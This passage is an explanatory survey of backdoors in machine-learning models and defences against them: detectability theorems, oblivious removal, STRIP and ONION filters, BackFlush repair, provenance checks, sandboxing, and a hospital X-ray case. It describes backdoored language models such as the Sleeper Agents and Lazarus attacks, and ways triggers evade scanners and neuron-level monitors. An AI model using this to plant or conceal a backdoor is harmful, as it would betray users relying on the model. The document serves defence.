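4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function in full. The attacker knows the defender's strategy but can't choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that letting the attacker choose it would make inserting an undetectable backdoor too easy.

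With unlimited computing time, the best chance of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender does well if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, so a backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch in this game.

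In the winning strategy, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function, then uses a learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input from these examples. The sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the suspicious input is probably a trigger.

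This general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The second result is a worst-case result about deliberately obfuscated circuits, which they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

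Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2^60. The inputs that follow the same paths as x* through both the original and the backdoored tree all get different answers from the two trees. These can make up at most one input in 2^60, so the two paths must include at least 60 questions in total, and at least one path must have 30 or more. The probability that a random input needs 30 or more questions in the original tree is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can reject any input that needs 30 or more questions.

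Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computes its answer. Extending the idea to other functions is difficult. They describe two Boolean formulas whose outputs differ on only one input, even though each possible combination of values at each gate in the backdoored formula occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that looked for unusual activity at individual gates would therefore miss the backdoor. Monitors that check each neuron in a neural network separately could fail for a similar reason.

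These theorems assume a random trigger, which is the main obstacle to applying them to downloaded models. Real attackers choose their triggers and can pick one that ordinary inputs never contain. Large networks also have a very large VC dimension, so the general guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) respond to the undetectability theorems by trying to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

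The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo some large number but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted P's answer for the input pair (x, y) would gain nothing, because the user never runs P directly on that pair.

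The same approach works for a model that predicts a number when the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two outputs to the suspicious input. Each point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space, so if the model is accurate on most inputs, the attacker can't have corrupted many of the points the defender might pick. The defender repeats the process and takes the median prediction.

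This defence needs only black-box access and no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With n features, for the defence to predict within δ of the right value, the original model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 100 features and an allowed error of 10, that is 0.005. The paper also gives methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

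The defence makes no security assumption about the model, and the defender can check the model's accuracy with an ordinary test. But it assumes that the true answers follow a simple pattern, which the attacker can't change. Nobody has shown that the true answers follow such a pattern when the task is recognising traffic signs or answering questions in English. The paper also shows that, without such an assumption, black-box cleaning is in general no easier than training a new model from scratch.

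## What can a user do with a model that no scan can clear?

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, warns in a Microsoft research post quoted by Pogorelec that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". A user who needs the model anyway can still lower the risk, though how much depends partly on what they can inspect.

### Which checks are possible

| Access | Checks | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
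|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Task tests, ICLScan, output loops | The model behaved normally on the inputs tried | Every trigger not tried |
| Weights | DECREE, Microsoft's scanner, weight statistics | No sign of the kinds of backdoor the scan looks for | Other triggers, and attacks built to pass |
| Weights and a reference model | Hashes, comparison of weights and activations | The copy is identical, or its changes look harmless | A backdoor already in the reference |
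| Training data | Search for poisoned examples | No recognisable poison in that data | Disguised poison, and later changes to the weights |

Many users are in the first row, though not by choice. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that CLIP is often used frozen inside other systems, whose operators have neither its weights nor clean images to test it with.

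A defender who has the weights but no reference model can look for suspicious edits. Zeng and colleagues report that defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the checkpoints edited with Lazarus, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%. That detection rate is good for such a small edit, but a user who relied on these defences would also reject about one clean model in ten.

If a user has a reference model, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with it before deployment and after each update. Benign fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, according to Pogorelec, whereas implanting neurons makes large changes to a few weight vectors. This difference is less useful for detecting a backdoor planted by ordinary training, which can also change the weights broadly.

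Access to the training data helps most when poisoned examples are easy to distinguish from clean ones. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that local outlier detection, which compares each example with its nearest neighbours, consistently identified poisoned image-caption pairs even when they made up as much as 10% of the data.

### STRIP

Run-time detection checks each input as it arrives, rather than the model itself. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter for image classifiers that relies on the observation that a trigger strong enough to work on any image also works when the image is heavily altered. The filter blends the incoming image with N clean ones and runs the classifier on the blends. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with other digits got various labels, but an 8 with the trigger was always classified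 as a 7.

The filter then calculates

H = average over the blends of −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

where y₁ to y_M are the probabilities the classifier gives to the M classes. H is close to zero if the classifier is sure of its answer for every blend. The user measures H on clean images and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of them fall below it.

With that threshold and 100 blends per image, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five tests. In the fifth, which used a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of the triggered images. It also caught a faint cartoon spread over the whole image, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse reportedly misses. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classification.

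STRIP relies on the trigger working on every image. If the trigger works only on images from certain classes, blending in an image from another class may stop it from working. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the user already has examples of triggered inputs.

Blending can also spoil the trigger. *MISA* (2021) reports backdoored traffic-sign and clothing classifiers for which the H values of clean and triggered images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. STRIP also flagged none of 20 triggered images in a small test in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024).

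### ONION and other text filters

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, filter text by deleting words that don't fit. A small language model, GPT-2, measures the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence and the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without word i. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more natural, so "cf" gets a high score and the filter removes it.

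Across three classification tasks and five attacks, the ONION filter lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. In a test on 912 film reviews with rare trigger words, the filter left the trigger in 222 reviews, and the attack worked on all of them. The attack also worked on 18% of the reviews from which the filter deleted the trigger. Sentence triggers were harder to filter, probably because their words fit together, and an attack using one still had a success rate of about 76% on the same task.

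Newer triggers often look like ordinary text. *SpecGuard* (2026) tested ONION on language models that generate text, using a score where guessing would get about 0.5. ONION scored 0.794 on rare words, 0.653 on triggers phrased as instructions, 0.502 on a trigger from *Sleeper Agents* and 0.226 on unusual sentence structures. The last score is far below chance, so ONION must have rated the triggered texts as less suspicious than the clean ones. Liu and colleagues, who created the emotional-style trigger, found that the *Sleeper Agents* attack still succeeded 100% of the time on news classification after ONION filtered the inputs.

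Other filters alter the text and check how the output changes. RAP, described in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), adds a word that makes a classifier less sure of clean inputs but not of triggered ones. By contrast, a method for generative models in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) rewords the prompt and flags it if the answer changes a lot, because rewording should destroy the trigger. That makes sense for a fixed phrase, but a trigger based on a topic would probably survive rewording.

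A filter also has to check everything the model reads. *SpecGuard* notes that triggers can arrive in system prompts or retrieved documents that an input filter doesn't inspect. In the Lazarus demonstration, the trigger was an error message from a server.

Users with the weights can monitor the model's internal layers while it runs. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks how the model processes the prompt and can block the answer before the model writes it. The monitor changed the model's speed by less than 0.1%.

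### Trying to remove a backdoor without finding it

A user can also treat every downloaded model as if it had a backdoor. There are several ways to do this:

- Pruning removes neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs, in the hope that some of them serve only the backdoor. This seems well suited to Lazarus, which edits such neurons. But it could also remove neurons needed for rare, legitimate inputs, and an attacker can use neurons that are active on ordinary inputs.
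- Distillation trains one model to imitate another. If the teacher is clean, or the examples never activate its backdoor, the student may not learn the attacker's behaviour.
- Merging averages the suspect's weights with those of clean models, which dilutes the backdoor.
- Further training on clean data may overwrite the backdoor, though often not completely.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight removal methods on three language models. For some of these methods, the table gives the range across the three models. Clean accuracy is measured on trivia questions, and perplexity (lower is better) on simple stories.

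| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93–99% | 91–98% | 5.5–5.8 |
| Merging with clean models | 20–27% | 92–99% | 13.1–15.2 |
| Mixing with a clean model, then fine-tuning | 27–35% | 81–93% | 10.3–16.1 |
| Distillation from a clean model | 44–60% | 89–97% | 10.2–11.6 |
| BackFlush | about 1% | 90–99% | 6.1–7.3 |

BackFlush teaches the model some new material, in this case science questions, and then makes it unlearn that material while it continues to train on clean data. The unlearning step minimises

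1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where h₀ is the model's original internal representation of the new material and h is the current one. This turns the representation round to face the opposite way. Rachapudi and colleagues observed that existing backdoors disappeared along with the science questions.

A task score is a poor test of a repair because it can miss damage to the model's other abilities. On one model, merging raised trivia accuracy from 98.3% to 99.0% but also raised perplexity on stories from 5.7 to 15.1, which means the model got worse at predicting them.

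The BackFlush figures come from the method's inventors, and the paper gives inconsistent sizes for two of the three models. The researchers trained the backdoors into the models themselves, using triggers such as typos and repeated words, so the results may not carry over to backdoors inserted by editing weights or to attackers who prepare for the repair. They could measure the remaining attack success rate only because they knew the triggers, so a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the repair has worked.

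### Where the file came from

Provenance checks show who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but someone who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake because creating one requires the maker's private key.

These checks work only if someone carries them out. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes four popular coding agents that were supposed to install only a reviewed version of a plugin, identified by its hash. None of them verified that the installed code matched the hash.

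A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a company can sign a model that it backdoored deliberately or unknowingly trained on poisoned text. Documentation of the training data helps outsiders judge how much of the data strangers could have written. But a list of sources won't reveal 250 poisoned documents, and the user usually can't confirm that the list is complete.

Removing a backdoor can make it harder to verify where a model came from. Any repair changes the weights, so the maker's hash and signature no longer match, and the user must record a new hash for the repaired file. Five of the seven rival methods that Rachapudi and colleagues tested also erased the model's watermark, a hidden mark of ownership.

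### Limiting what the model can do

The planted command in the Lazarus demonstration downloaded a script that could have contained anything. The researchers therefore conclude, according to The Hacker News, that the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do, not on the size of the edit. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated sandbox, restricting outgoing network traffic, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Blocking unknown addresses would have stopped the download even if every scan had missed the backdoor.

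These limits also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes, jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in a web page. In Cohere's test, Qwen's upload failed because there was no internet connection, and it would have failed whether or not a backdoor had caused the attempt.

Restricting a model's permissions can't prevent harm caused by the output it is meant to produce. A coding agent in a sandbox can still write insecure code that its owner later releases, and an image classifier can give a wrong label without any permissions. In such cases, the user has to limit which actions depend on the output.

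### A hospital with a downloaded encoder

Suppose a hospital wants to sort chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists see the most serious ones first. It has downloaded an image encoder and has its own labelled X-rays. It could proceed in this order:

1. Scan the file for malware before opening it, because a model file can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it, as Microsoft warns. Then load it on a machine without a network connection.
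2. Check the maker's signature or hash. If the file is someone else's modified copy, use the original or compare the two.
3. Scan the encoder with DECREE, which looks for small patches.
4. Train the classifier and break down its errors by X-ray machine, by ward and by visible objects such as pacemakers. Errors that share an object and a wrong label deserve a closer look.
5. Scan the finished system, since fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor. The classifier now has classes, so Neural Cleanse can run too.
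6. Try a run-time filter on clean X-rays. With 500 X-rays a day, a 1% false alarm rate means five extra checks. STRIP may do worse than that here, because a blend of two normal X-rays could look clearly normal to the classifier and give a low H.
7. Let the system change the order of the queue but never remove an X-ray from it, and set a deadline for a radiologist to read each one.

A clean scan may lower the chance of a backdoor only slightly. Suppose the hospital's encoder has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor before it is scanned. The scanner detects 95% of patch triggers but no whole-image triggers, and it wrongly flags 2% of clean encoders. If attackers use the two kinds of trigger equally often, a clean scan lowers the chance to about one in 1,900.

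An attacker would still have to get the trigger into an X-ray, so the hospital should restrict who can alter images between the machine and the classifier, and log any changes. If a triggered image got through and the system marked an urgent X-ray as normal, the deadline would limit how long the patient waited. A four-hour deadline could still be too long for someone with a collapsed lung.
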